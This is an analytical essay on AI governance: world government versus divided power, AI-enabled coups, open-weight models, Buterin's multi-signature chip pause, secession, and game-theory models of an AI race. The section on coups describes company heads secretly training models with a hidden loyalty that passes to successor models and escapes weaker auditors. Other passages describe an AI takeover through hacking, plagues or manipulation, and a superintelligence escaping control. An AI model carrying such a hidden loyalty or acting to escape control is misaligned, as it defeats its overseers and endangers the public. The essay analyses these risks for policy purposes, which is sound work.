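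Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years, and last for at least 1,000 more, at 5%. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. If those were the only two possible futures, his overall 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world government. He admits that the numbers are guesswork.

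Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but if it decayed, there would be no outside world to act as a safety valve. The law professor Somin (2017) adds in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that voters already know too little about their national governments and would find a world government even harder to judge.

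Bostrom also raised the possibility that one country could use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the others. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent any country from keeping a monopoly on the breakthrough long enough to do this. His reply looks weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader might be several generations ahead by the time rivals had copied the first system.

The historical evidence is also thin. Caplan counts the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation, and ordinary dictatorships, which demand less of people, have often survived contact with free countries. In his 2008 talk *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes complained of a libertarian bias among people who study catastrophes and pointed out that anarchy has risks too.

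Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action. By his estimates, moving from many countries to one adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of totalitarianism. Someone who thinks permanent totalitarianism is as bad as extinction should accept that increase to escape a 50% risk of extinction, but not a 10% risk. But a treaty on AI would leave nearly 200 governments in place, so it would presumably add much less risk of totalitarianism.

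### How a few people could seize power with AI

In Caplan's account, tyrannies soften because rulers need officials, and officials can lose faith. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove that need. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI surpassed top experts at the work that matters for seizing power, and could control robots that replaced soldiers, one person might not need them, though today's systems are far from this capable.

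A head of state might get AI systems that are openly loyal to him. As commander-in-chief, he could insist that military robots obey him, perhaps during a crisis that left no time to settle what they should do if his orders broke the law. The head of an AI company could act in secret, perhaps by ordering his AI engineers to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually the army would buy some of them. Auditors might miss the loyalty if their own AI tools were weaker than the company's.

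A small group could also keep the best models for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to itself. It wouldn't need to control the whole army to seize power. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Forethought thinks using AI to seize power would be easier if a country merged its AI companies into one project. No outsider would have the skill to check the project's models for hidden loyalties, and the government would depend on one supplier. If there were several projects of similar ability, each could use its models to monitor the others' models. Forethought therefore advises governments to buy military AI from more than one developer and to ensure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants them to avoid centralising development unless other risks make it necessary. It concedes that a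 single project could reduce racing, invest more in safety and protect its models better against theft. Having several companies isn't enough protection on its own, because the executives of any leading company might still try to seize power.

This argument is a serious problem for MAGIC, the proposed international monopoly, which would let only vetted scientists see its most advanced research. It counts much less against a halt, because AI of this kind can't be used for a coup if nobody builds it. The body that enforces the halt could still abuse its own powers, however.

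### Resilience and defensive technology

Many supporters of divided power also distrust non-proliferation, the policy of limiting who may have powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such limits are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. If most hospitals, banks and schools relied on the same two or three models, one flaw could affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that superintelligence is a useful basis for policy.

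Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They would put many defences where attacks arrive instead of inside the model. For example, a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a user who is selling something from one who is stealing passwords, but a spam filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead.

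Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, takes superintelligence more seriously but also wants better defences. He proposed building them faster in *My techno-optimism*, an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). Unchained quotes his objection to plans for saving the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He also worried that MAGIC could become a minimal world government, and that people don't seem to trust any specific way of running one, according to BlockTempo. Most respondents to his Twitter polls preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group control it. His followers aren't a fair sample of the public, but the result shows that fear of central power can also lead people to support a delay.

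In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says the name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He proposes that researchers speed up technologies that protect people without giving central authorities more power. His examples include pocket air testers, better ventilation, open-source vaccines, and mathematical proofs that software works as intended. He expects that an AI trying to take over would hack computers, release a plague or manipulate people. Defences against these threats would also help against criminals and hostile governments.

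Buterin thinks defence and liberty support each other. Where attacking is easy, people tend to fight until the strongest takes control, or they accept a protector who never leaves. He therefore also criticises people who want to spread AI as widely as possible without improving defences. He suggests encouraging those defences by making the owners of computers and laboratory equipment liable if an AI hijacks their property and causes a catastrophe.

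Much of the case for many independent centres of control depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Clean indoor air would slow the spread of many airborne viruses, including ones nobody has seen yet. Nobody knows whether a similarly broad defence exists against a superintelligence that keeps finding new kinds of attack.

### A pause that needs several signatures

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready. If liability rules weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment.

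Under his plan, every new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that shut the chip down unless three major international bodies each supplied a signature every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would apply to all chips equally, so the bodies couldn't keep one data centre running without keeping them all running. Any one body could start a pause by refusing to sign. The scheme would not apply to consumer computers.

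Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design because governments usually exempt their armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe. The design also limits what a corrupt body could gain, because that body could switch off everyone's chips but couldn't reserve them for an ally. Buterin prefers this design to American export controls, which restrain only America's rivals.

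Requiring all three signatures to keep chips running makes a pause easy to start, including by mistake. If each body independently has a 70% chance of refusing to sign when a pause is necessary, there is a 97% chance that at least one refuses and the pause happens. But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, there is a 14% chance of a needless shutdown that year. If chips needed only two of the three signatures, the chance of a needless shutdown would fall to 0.7%, but a necessary pause would happen only 78% of the time. A needless shutdown would be harmful because it would also stop industrial chips that run existing models for hospitals and businesses. Fithian's ten-year pause avoids this harm by letting people keep the AI they have.

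The scheme would not affect chips made before it began, and governments might secretly make new ones without the component. Buterin suggests random inspections. Better algorithms would also weaken the pause. If they became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, they would cancel a 90% cut in computing power in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. Buterin calls the plan a stopgap, since a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

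### Weakest links and best shots

Supporters of an agreement and supporters of divided power often have different kinds of problem in mind. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described both in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). In a weakest-link problem, one failure spoils the result for everyone. For example, if each citizen of a low-lying island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone gets flooded. In a best-shot problem, one success is enough. If several anti-missile batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, the city is safe as long as one of them hits it.

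Scott Barrett applied these ideas to international cooperation in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because a single country where the virus still spread could have reinfected the others. Deflecting an asteroid would take only one capable country.

Restraint on AI is a weakest-link problem if any defector could build something that endangers everyone. If an agreement needs all *n* parties to comply, and each independently does so with probability *p*, the agreement holds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. When each party has a 95% chance of complying, the probability is 86% for three parties, 60% for ten and 8% for fifty.

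In Caplan's account, liberty is closer to a best-shot problem, because one free country can undermine tyranny elsewhere. If each of *n* centres independently has a probability *q* of falling to a tyrant, the probability that they all fall is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. For three centres with *q* at 30%, that is 2.7%.

| Parties or centres | Agreement holds (each 95% reliable) | All centres fall (each 30% likely, independent) | All centres fall (same 30%, including a 10% shared cause) |
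|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 86% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 60% | Less than 0.001% | 10% |
| 50 | 8% | Almost zero | 10% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why the first few centres matter most. Going from one centre to three removes nearly all of the risk to liberty, if the centres are independent. Going from three to ten can remove at most the remaining 2.7 percentage points, and it lowers the chance that the agreement holds by 26 points.

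The assumption that centres fall independently is doubtful. A depression or an ideology can bring down several democracies at once, as happened between the world wars. Several armies could buy AI from developers who had all built on the same model, and their systems could share its hidden loyalty. One captured country with much better AI might also conquer the rest. If a shared cause has a 10% chance of bringing down every centre, the chance that all fall is at least 10%, however many centres there are. The last column of the table assumes such a cause but keeps each centre's overall risk at 30%. With three centres, the chance that all fall is then 11%, about four times the result of the independent calculation.

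If all the parties to an agreement fear the same disaster and trust the same inspections, they will tend to comply together. In the extreme case, where either everyone complies or nobody does, an agreement among fifty parties is as reliable as a single party. Supporters of a treaty therefore want governments to respond to the same evidence, while supporters of divided power want them to be different enough not to fail together.

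The risk of a breach also grows with time. If each party has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement for one year, three parties have only a 21% chance of all keeping it for ten. But a country that falls to a tyrant may recover while free rivals remain, so division is safer than this simple calculation implies. The disagreement is partly about which failure would be permanent. Scher and colleagues think a single breach could kill everyone, while Caplan fears that a world ruled by a tyrant might never free itself.

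The two calculations also don't have to use the same *n*. The world could have nearly 200 sovereign governments, only three with developers able to build frontier AI. An agreement would then need only three parties, and all the governments could still help protect liberty. This would work only if countries without frontier AI could stay independent of those that had it.

### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights is the most thorough way to spread AI capability. Users can keep running the model even if the developer goes bankrupt or its government turns hostile. They can use it without sending private data to a company, and outside researchers can study its internal workings. Wide access also makes a coup harder to plan in secret, because the plotters' opponents have good AI advisers too.

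The protection this gives depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the lag averaged about three months. That estimate is more than a year old, and the same lag may now mean a larger gap in ability. If capabilities are advancing twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, three months covers twice the gap. Comparisons of published models also leave out unreleased ones. Forethought points out that developers use new models internally for months before release, so a would-be dictator inside a company could be much further ahead than the public estimates indicate.

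The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them after release. A company that discovers a danger in a closed model can switch the model off, but it can't delete thousands of copies of an open model from other people's computers. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with some further training, which Buterin describes as a speed bump.

For the most dangerous abilities, each additional user raises the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a published model let 100,000 people make a pandemic virus, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing it, which is below the rate Bostrom finds plausible. The chance that at least one would do it is about 10%. With a million such people, it is 63%. Current open-weight models don't make it nearly this easy, since anyone making a virus also needs materials and laboratory skill. But because the risk grows with the number of users, even someone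 who strongly favours decentralisation might make an exception for biological weapons.

Forethought recommends different access for different abilities. It would share political and strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, and keep weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies. This is hard with published weights, because anyone who downloads a general-purpose model gets all its abilities. A developer would have to remove the dangerous abilities so well that users couldn't restore them, or offer the model only through a monitored service. Waiting a year before publishing might also help, if defenders used the time to fix the weaknesses the model could find.

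### One international body or many

Politically divided authorities can still cooperate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric governance, in which many authorities make rules at different scales. She and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that small and medium-sized forces generally did better than large ones at patrols and other direct services, but that crime laboratories worked better at a larger scale. By the same logic, towns and states might regulate AI in schools and hospitals while an international body kept the registry of chips.

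Ostrom also studied fisheries and irrigation systems, where local users often managed a shared resource well without a central authority. They could usually see who was cheating and start with small penalties. A village that managed its water badly didn't destroy the others, and they could learn from its mistakes. This is good evidence for using many authorities where failures are visible and limited, but it is less relevant to a secret training run that could endanger everyone.

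In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compare one international AI body with a collection of smaller ones. A single body would have more political influence, avoid duplicated work, and stop governments from taking each dispute to whichever forum suited them best. But it might take years to create, adapt slowly to new technology, and have to weaken its rules to attract members. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed body with a coherent set of tasks could be useful, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

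Their warning applies to the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, because either the United States or China could block changes to it. A narrower body that only counted chips and reported incidents would do less damage if it turned out badly, and governments could build other agreements around it. But it couldn't stop a dangerous project by itself.

### State laws and federal pre-emption

Americans are having a similar argument about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years without setting federal rules in their place, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks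 and report serious incidents.

Amodei argued in his November 2026 essay that a federal law should set minimum safety rules and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies that comply with the federal law to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Zvi agrees with both points. He would accept federal pre-emption of state law on more ordinary matters, such as deepfakes and content labels, but only a very narrow version for frontier AI. He notes that newer pre-emption proposals at least offer some federal rules in return.

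One large state can have a lot of influence, because a company is unlikely to train a separate model for California. A good law there may be enough to make developers more careful everywhere, even if other states have weak rules, but a bad one can burden the whole country. This is one reason companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, prefer a national standard.

State laws are also easier to correct than a federal ceiling. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and some modified versions that cost more than $10 million. Buterin thinks the bill was too closely tied to the technology of the time. DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for a reported $6 million, far below that threshold. If one state had passed such a rule, others could have learned from the mistake and chosen a better measure.

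A federal floor would keep this advantage while preventing developers from moving to whichever state had the weakest rules. It wouldn't satisfy companies that object to following several sets of rules, and Congress could still set the floor very low.

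## Secession and exit as a check on central control

A Californian who dislikes the state's taxes can move to Texas, and California's legislators know it. Some opponents of central power want people to have the same kind of choice between countries. They argue that if people can leave a ruler and take their money with them, the ruler has to offer them acceptable terms. This theory is much older than the debate about AI and comes mostly from the economics of taxation.

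### How the threat of leaving works

The economist Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, described a problem with public goods such as parks and police. Voters who expect to enjoy them anyway have a reason to understate how much they want them, so that others pay. Moving gets around this problem because families show what they want when they choose between, say, a suburb with good schools and one with a golf course. Officials who charge more than similar towns for the same services lose their jobs.

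Tiebout's model depends on the strong assumptions that people can move freely, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. It also assumes that they live on dividends, so nobody has to stay for work, and that nothing one town does helps or harms its neighbours. Tiebout knew that real towns affect each other, for example when one has poor law enforcement, and thought that large effects of this kind might justify some integration.

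Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, called leaving "exit" and speaking up "voice". Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, he linked easy exit to the absence of a state in some aboriginal societies. He also noted that Montesquieu and Adam Smith praised movable wealth as a restraint on arbitrary taxes. But this restraint mainly helped the wealthy, and Hirschman was less enthusiastic about the capital flight of his own time, which could stop governments from making reforms.

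Secession lets people leave a government without moving, which James Buchanan and Roger Faith called "internal exit" in their 1987 paper *Secession and the Limits of Taxation*. In a simplified version of their argument, a region that could supply its own public services at a cost of *C* gains by seceding once its taxes exceed *C*, so a ruler who wants to keep the region can't tax it more than that. Rota Graziosi (2003), in *The theory of 'Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*, pointed out that they had neglected how separation affects markets and incomes. If the region would also lose income *L*, the ruler can tax it up to *C* + *L*. A region that could run its own services for $20 billion a year but would lose $8 billion a year in income from trade has no financial reason to leave until its annual taxes exceed $28 billion.

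In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's political division made modern economic growth possible, though it also led to terrible wars and colonial conquest. After Rome fell, no empire again ruled most of Europe for long, so people whom one ruler turned away could try another. Columbus eventually sailed for Spain after failing to persuade the king of Portugal. In China, a single court could end the great ocean voyages of the early fifteenth century. Scheidel's history supports the view that division stops any one ruler from blocking a technology, which worries people who want to halt AI.

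Governments don't always yield to the threat of exit. HuffPost's *Managed Decline* points out that France reacted to the departure of talented people with a 75% tax on very high incomes. France let the tax lapse after two years, though, so the government may just have been slow to yield.

### Seasteads, charter cities and network states

States claim nearly all the land on Earth, so some people who want to create new states have turned to the sea. The Seasteading Institute, founded in 2008 with money from the investor Peter Thiel, promotes floating settlements. Its co-founder Patri Friedman imagined homes that could detach and float to another community, which would make moving almost as easy as Tiebout assumed. In 2019 a couple tried living in a small floating home off Phuket. The Thai navy removed it, and the authorities accused the couple of threatening Thailand's sovereignty.

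Charter cities are new cities with their own rules inside an existing country. The economist Paul Romer proposed them in 2009 as a way for poor countries to try better institutions, perhaps with a foreign government's help. Honduras later let private investors run largely self-governing zones, including Próspera on the island of Roatán. Its Congress repealed the law in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in 2024. These decisions showed that Próspera's investors were still within the Honduran state's reach, although they have demanded almost $11 billion in compensation.

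Balaji Srinivasan's *The Network State* (2022) proposes that an online community learn to act together, buy land in many places, and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. The European University Institute's *Functional local & network sovereignties* objects that the goal is still a conventional state, and favors communities that share values and objectives without competing for territory. In a 2016 paper described in P2P Foundation's *Cryptosecession as Non-Territorial Exit from State-Based Taxation*, the economists Trent MacDonald and Jason Potts model people who switch to non-territorial jurisdictions. The easier it is to switch in their model, the less a government can exploit its taxpayers.

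Some writers apply exit directly to AI. An essay from Blockchain Commons, which works on digital identity and privacy, argues that a capability that depends on someone's approval is a permission, not a right, and recommends leaving systems that require such approval. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) proposes replacing surveillance and coercion with open alignment research and personal "guardian" AIs that each user controls. People could do much of this with open-weight models and without new territory, but they would still need chips and electricity, which require a physical location.

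### Thiel's one-world state

In his 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, Thiel named cyberspace, outer space and the sea as places where people might escape politics. He has since warned that there may be nowhere left to escape to. He uses the biblical figure of the Antichrist to mean a world ruler or system of world rule that gains power by promising peace and safety.

In *Apocalypse Now*, a 2024 Hoover Institution interview, Peter Thiel suggests that the world would submit to the Antichrist out of fear. People have known since 1945 that technology could destroy civilisation, and someone who talked constantly about Armageddon might persuade them to accept powers they would otherwise refuse. He says a world state would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from programming dangerous AI. Nothing outside that state could check its power, and he expects its taxes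 to be very high because nobody could move away.

Thiel developed the argument in four lectures in 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he named Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the Antichrist's "legionnaires" and complained that tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance already make it hard to hide money. According to *EA as Antichrist*, Thiel sees AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation, which is one reason a halt alarms him so much. Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) describes a July 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe that treats worldwide treaties and coordinated AI moratoriums as structures a future world ruler could use, even if the people building them mean well.

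Thiel is right that fear can lead people to accept a lot of central power. Bostrom's freedom tags are close to what Thiel describes. Most proposals for a halt would monitor data centres rather than keystrokes, but better algorithms could push governments towards closer surveillance. Thiel also says people should worry more about a world state than about catastrophe because nobody worries about a world state. This argument is weaker, because neglecting a danger doesn't make it more likely, and Caplan, Buterin and Altman have all warned about concentrated power.

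Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks a lot like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, and that calling them legionnaires of the Antichrist makes it impossible to debate regulation in good faith. Thiel's interests are a reason for caution but don't refute his argument. The second objection is fair, though Caplan made an argument similar to Thiel's about world government without relying on theology.

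Thiel's view also offers little support for founding tiny countries. He looks for a katechon, a biblical term for whatever holds the Antichrist back. According to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, he thinks anything too weak to become the Antichrist would probably make a poor katechon. His main candidate for both roles is the United States. If he is right, seasteads are too weak to prevent a world state, and only a great power can do it.

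### Chips, power and models

If a network state bought an island and declared independence, its citizens could download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. Building a frontier model would be much harder. Even 100,000 chips, probably fewer than GPT-6 Astra needed, would cost $3 billion at around $30,000 each. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would need 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. The island would also have to buy the chips from one of a few suppliers, whose governments could forbid the sale, so by Blockchain Commons' test it would have frontier AI by permission.

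In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore describe a trade-off in country size. A larger country spreads the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers, but more of its people live under policies they dislike. In their basic model, the most efficient number of countries is inversely proportional to the square root of the fixed cost of each government. If every country needed its own frontier AI, and this quadrupled the fixed cost, the efficient number of countries would halve.

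Alesina and Spolaore find that economic integration leads to more countries, because a small country can use the world market instead of relying on its own. A small country that could freely buy AI services wouldn't have to build a frontier model, but it would depend on the seller. Two competing sellers would reduce that dependence, because if the United States refused to supply chips or models, the country could turn to China. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would weaken this protection by having the United States and China jointly control access.

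### Defence against a stronger state

The simple version of Buchanan and Faith's argument assumes that the ruler lets the region secede, but a real ruler can threaten force. If resisting would cost the region *D*, the ruler can charge up to *C* + *L* + *D*. A state with far better AI could make *D* very large without risking many soldiers, for instance by shutting down the region's power grid. In the earlier example, a threat of $30 billion in damage would raise the limit on the region's taxes from $28 billion to $58 billion for that year.

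The Elysian's *Yes, let's abolish federal governments* offers Norway as a more hopeful model. Norway seceded from Sweden in 1905 and now has open borders and free trade with much of Europe, while keeping its own currency and foreign policy. The essay proposes that other small countries secede and join similar arrangements. But independence alone didn't keep Norway safe. Germany invaded in 1940 despite Norway's neutrality, and in 1949 Norway helped found NATO. A small country facing a state with much better AI would also need allies with good AI, and would probably have to accept some of their conditions.

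### Havens and new parties to a treaty

Tiebout's assumption that towns don't harm their neighbours fails badly for dangerous AI. If the United States banned some kinds of training, a company might move the work to a country that allowed it, much as companies move profits to tax havens. The Tax Justice Network calls Tiebout's paper arguably the main intellectual foundation for tax competition. Tax havens reduce other countries' revenue, but dangerous training abroad could cause a catastrophe in countries that had voted to prevent it.

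A seastead would probably be a poor haven for large training runs because it couldn't easily get the chips. An existing country with money and energy would be a better haven. Banned research is easier to move than training, since a few dozen researchers in one office could publish a better algorithm from anywhere.

Havens can also lead governments to centralise power. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies, largely because companies had been shifting profits to low-tax countries. An AI haven could provoke a much stronger response. It might give governments a reason to create a world government, even if its founders wanted to escape one, and it could lead to the military strikes that the draft treaty would allow as a last resort.

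Secession can also add a party to every later agreement, and each extra party that could break an agreement makes it less likely to hold. The breakup of the Soviet Union left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Moving all the warheads to Russia took until 1996 and required separate negotiations with the other three. A seceding village with a few open-weight models would matter far less. If California left the United States, it would take Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with it, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would no longer cover much of frontier AI development.

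### Settlements in space

Some people hope that settlements on other planets would be too far away for anyone on Earth to control, and that humanity would survive there if Earth didn't. Maureen Dowd reported in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Elon Musk had described Mars as a refuge from rogue AI, and that Demis Hassabis replied that AI would follow people there. Distance is weaker protection against AI than against soldiers, because people take months to reach Mars but a radio signal carrying software takes 3 to 22 minutes. Settlers would also depend on Earth for chips and spare parts for decades at least.

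The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space settlement would make humanity less safe. Governments would find it hard to restrain dangerous technologies across the solar system, and settlers able to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. He also doubts that the settlers would be free, because whoever controlled the air in a sealed habitat would have enormous power over everyone inside. He wants humanity to give up colonisation for the foreseeable future.

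Deudney's argument is strongest for settlements that no longer need Earth, because those that still do would remain largely under its control. Self-sufficient settlements might preserve liberty if a tyrant took over Earth, but they could also become havens where no treaty could be enforced.

### Who benefits from leaving

The threat of exit restrains a government that needs the people who might leave. A government that loses a region loses its taxes but no longer has to pay for its services, so it has a financial reason to bargain only while the taxes exceed the cost of the services. If AI did most of the work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, many people might cost a government more than they paid in tax, and it might prefer that they leave. The owners of data centres could still bargain by threatening to leave, so exit might protect them better than it would protect ordinary people.

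The people who leave also need somewhere better to go. The philosopher Allen Buchanan notes that secession may only create more states with the same kind of authority. A new country could spy on its citizens as much as the old one did. A company that owned a charter city might be harder to vote out than a government.

Exit is most useful against a bad policy whose effects stay within one territory, such as a high tax or a ban on AI tutors in schools. A region that can defend itself, or has reliable allies, could secede and adopt better rules. Exit helps much less against an engineered virus or a superintelligence, which wouldn't stop at a border. People who seceded from the United States would still be exposed to whatever American companies built, but could no longer vote on it.

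## How competitive incentives affect restraint

Companies and governments that fear the same disaster may still race towards it, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can show when rivals would hold back out of self-interest and when someone would have to force them to.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain AI development or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative.

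| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The choice between racing and restraint is a prisoner's dilemma for the United States and China. If China restrains itself, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. The United States therefore races whatever China does, and China, facing the same payoffs, does too. Each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

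Suppose both governments come to believe that a superintelligence built in a race might escape everyone's control. This danger lowers each government's payoff by 3 points in every outcome except mutual restraint, so they are now playing a different game.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| United States races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. If China holds back, the United States now prefers to hold back too, because its payoff is 3 rather than 2. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing, since it faces the danger either way and at least avoids falling behind. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

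Suppose a country gains *A* by restraining when the other restrains, and loses *B* by restraining when the other races. Restraint is the better choice when the chance that the other country restrains is above *B* / (*A* + *B*). Here *A* and *B* are both 1, so each country has to be more than 50% sure that the other will restrain. If the shared danger subtracted 6 points instead of 3, *A* would be 4 and the threshold would fall to 20%. If it subtracted less than 2 points, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be the better choice however much the countries trusted each other.

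### Which table is right

Much of the dispute over restraint is about which of these games the United States and China are playing. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" in a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formal version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both cut safety work to the minimum. But this result follows from the formula, which leaves out any catastrophe that would hit both countries. The paper's reason is that governments fear defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI only as a future one. That may be true today, but governments'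 fears could change.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the AI race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a country if the chance that its rival will also show restraint is greater than one in nine.

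A government could believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still race to build it. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. Racing looks safer, at 10% against 20%. If an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, holding back would look safer without any change in values.

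In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find four possible situations instead of two. They assume a racing country has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe, and they vary how bad each country thinks it would be. If both consider it a small loss compared with the prize for winning, both race. If both consider it bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, they may be in a stag hunt, or the leading country may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. That last situation is close to what Trump says he fears. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two countries are nearly level, and that a pause becomes easier if the winner gains less or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

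### Why a race could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman base their case on two beliefs that supporters of racing usually hold: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that if both are true, a country that races would have to overcome three dangers and might destroy what it was trying to protect.

The first danger is war, because China might attack an American superintelligence project that threatened its survival, as in the MAIM theory of deterrence. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the threat, didn't find out about the project, or expected to win the race itself. But if China didn't understand the threat, there would be no race. A project with hundreds of thousands of chips would be hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States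 would have no time to spare for safety. Good security would stop Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

The United States might also lose control of the system. Gradual progress would let other countries keep up, so a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden jump in ability. Developers would then have very little time to learn how to control the system, and losing control of something that could defeat any army would be disastrous.

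Even if the United States kept control of the system, the few people running it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and voters that the country had over China. A race would make this worse because they would have to work quickly and in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises similar objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. It adds that he seems to assume the United States could then intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences.

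If the United States had an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, it would get past all three only about half the time. This argument is strong against people who want to race because they think superintelligence would be decisive, but much weaker against those who expect AI to bring gradual economic and military gains. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, but a rival may find it hard to tell the difference.

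Katzke and Futerman's argument also doesn't prove that the race is a stag hunt, because mutual racing is bad in a prisoner's dilemma too. They need to show that a country would do worse by racing while others hold back than by joining them in restraint. Racing with no close rival would be less dangerous than racing against one, because the country would have more time for safety and less reason to fear an attack. The race is a stag hunt only if the remaining danger outweighs the benefit of winning.

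### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by choosing less safety.

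Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

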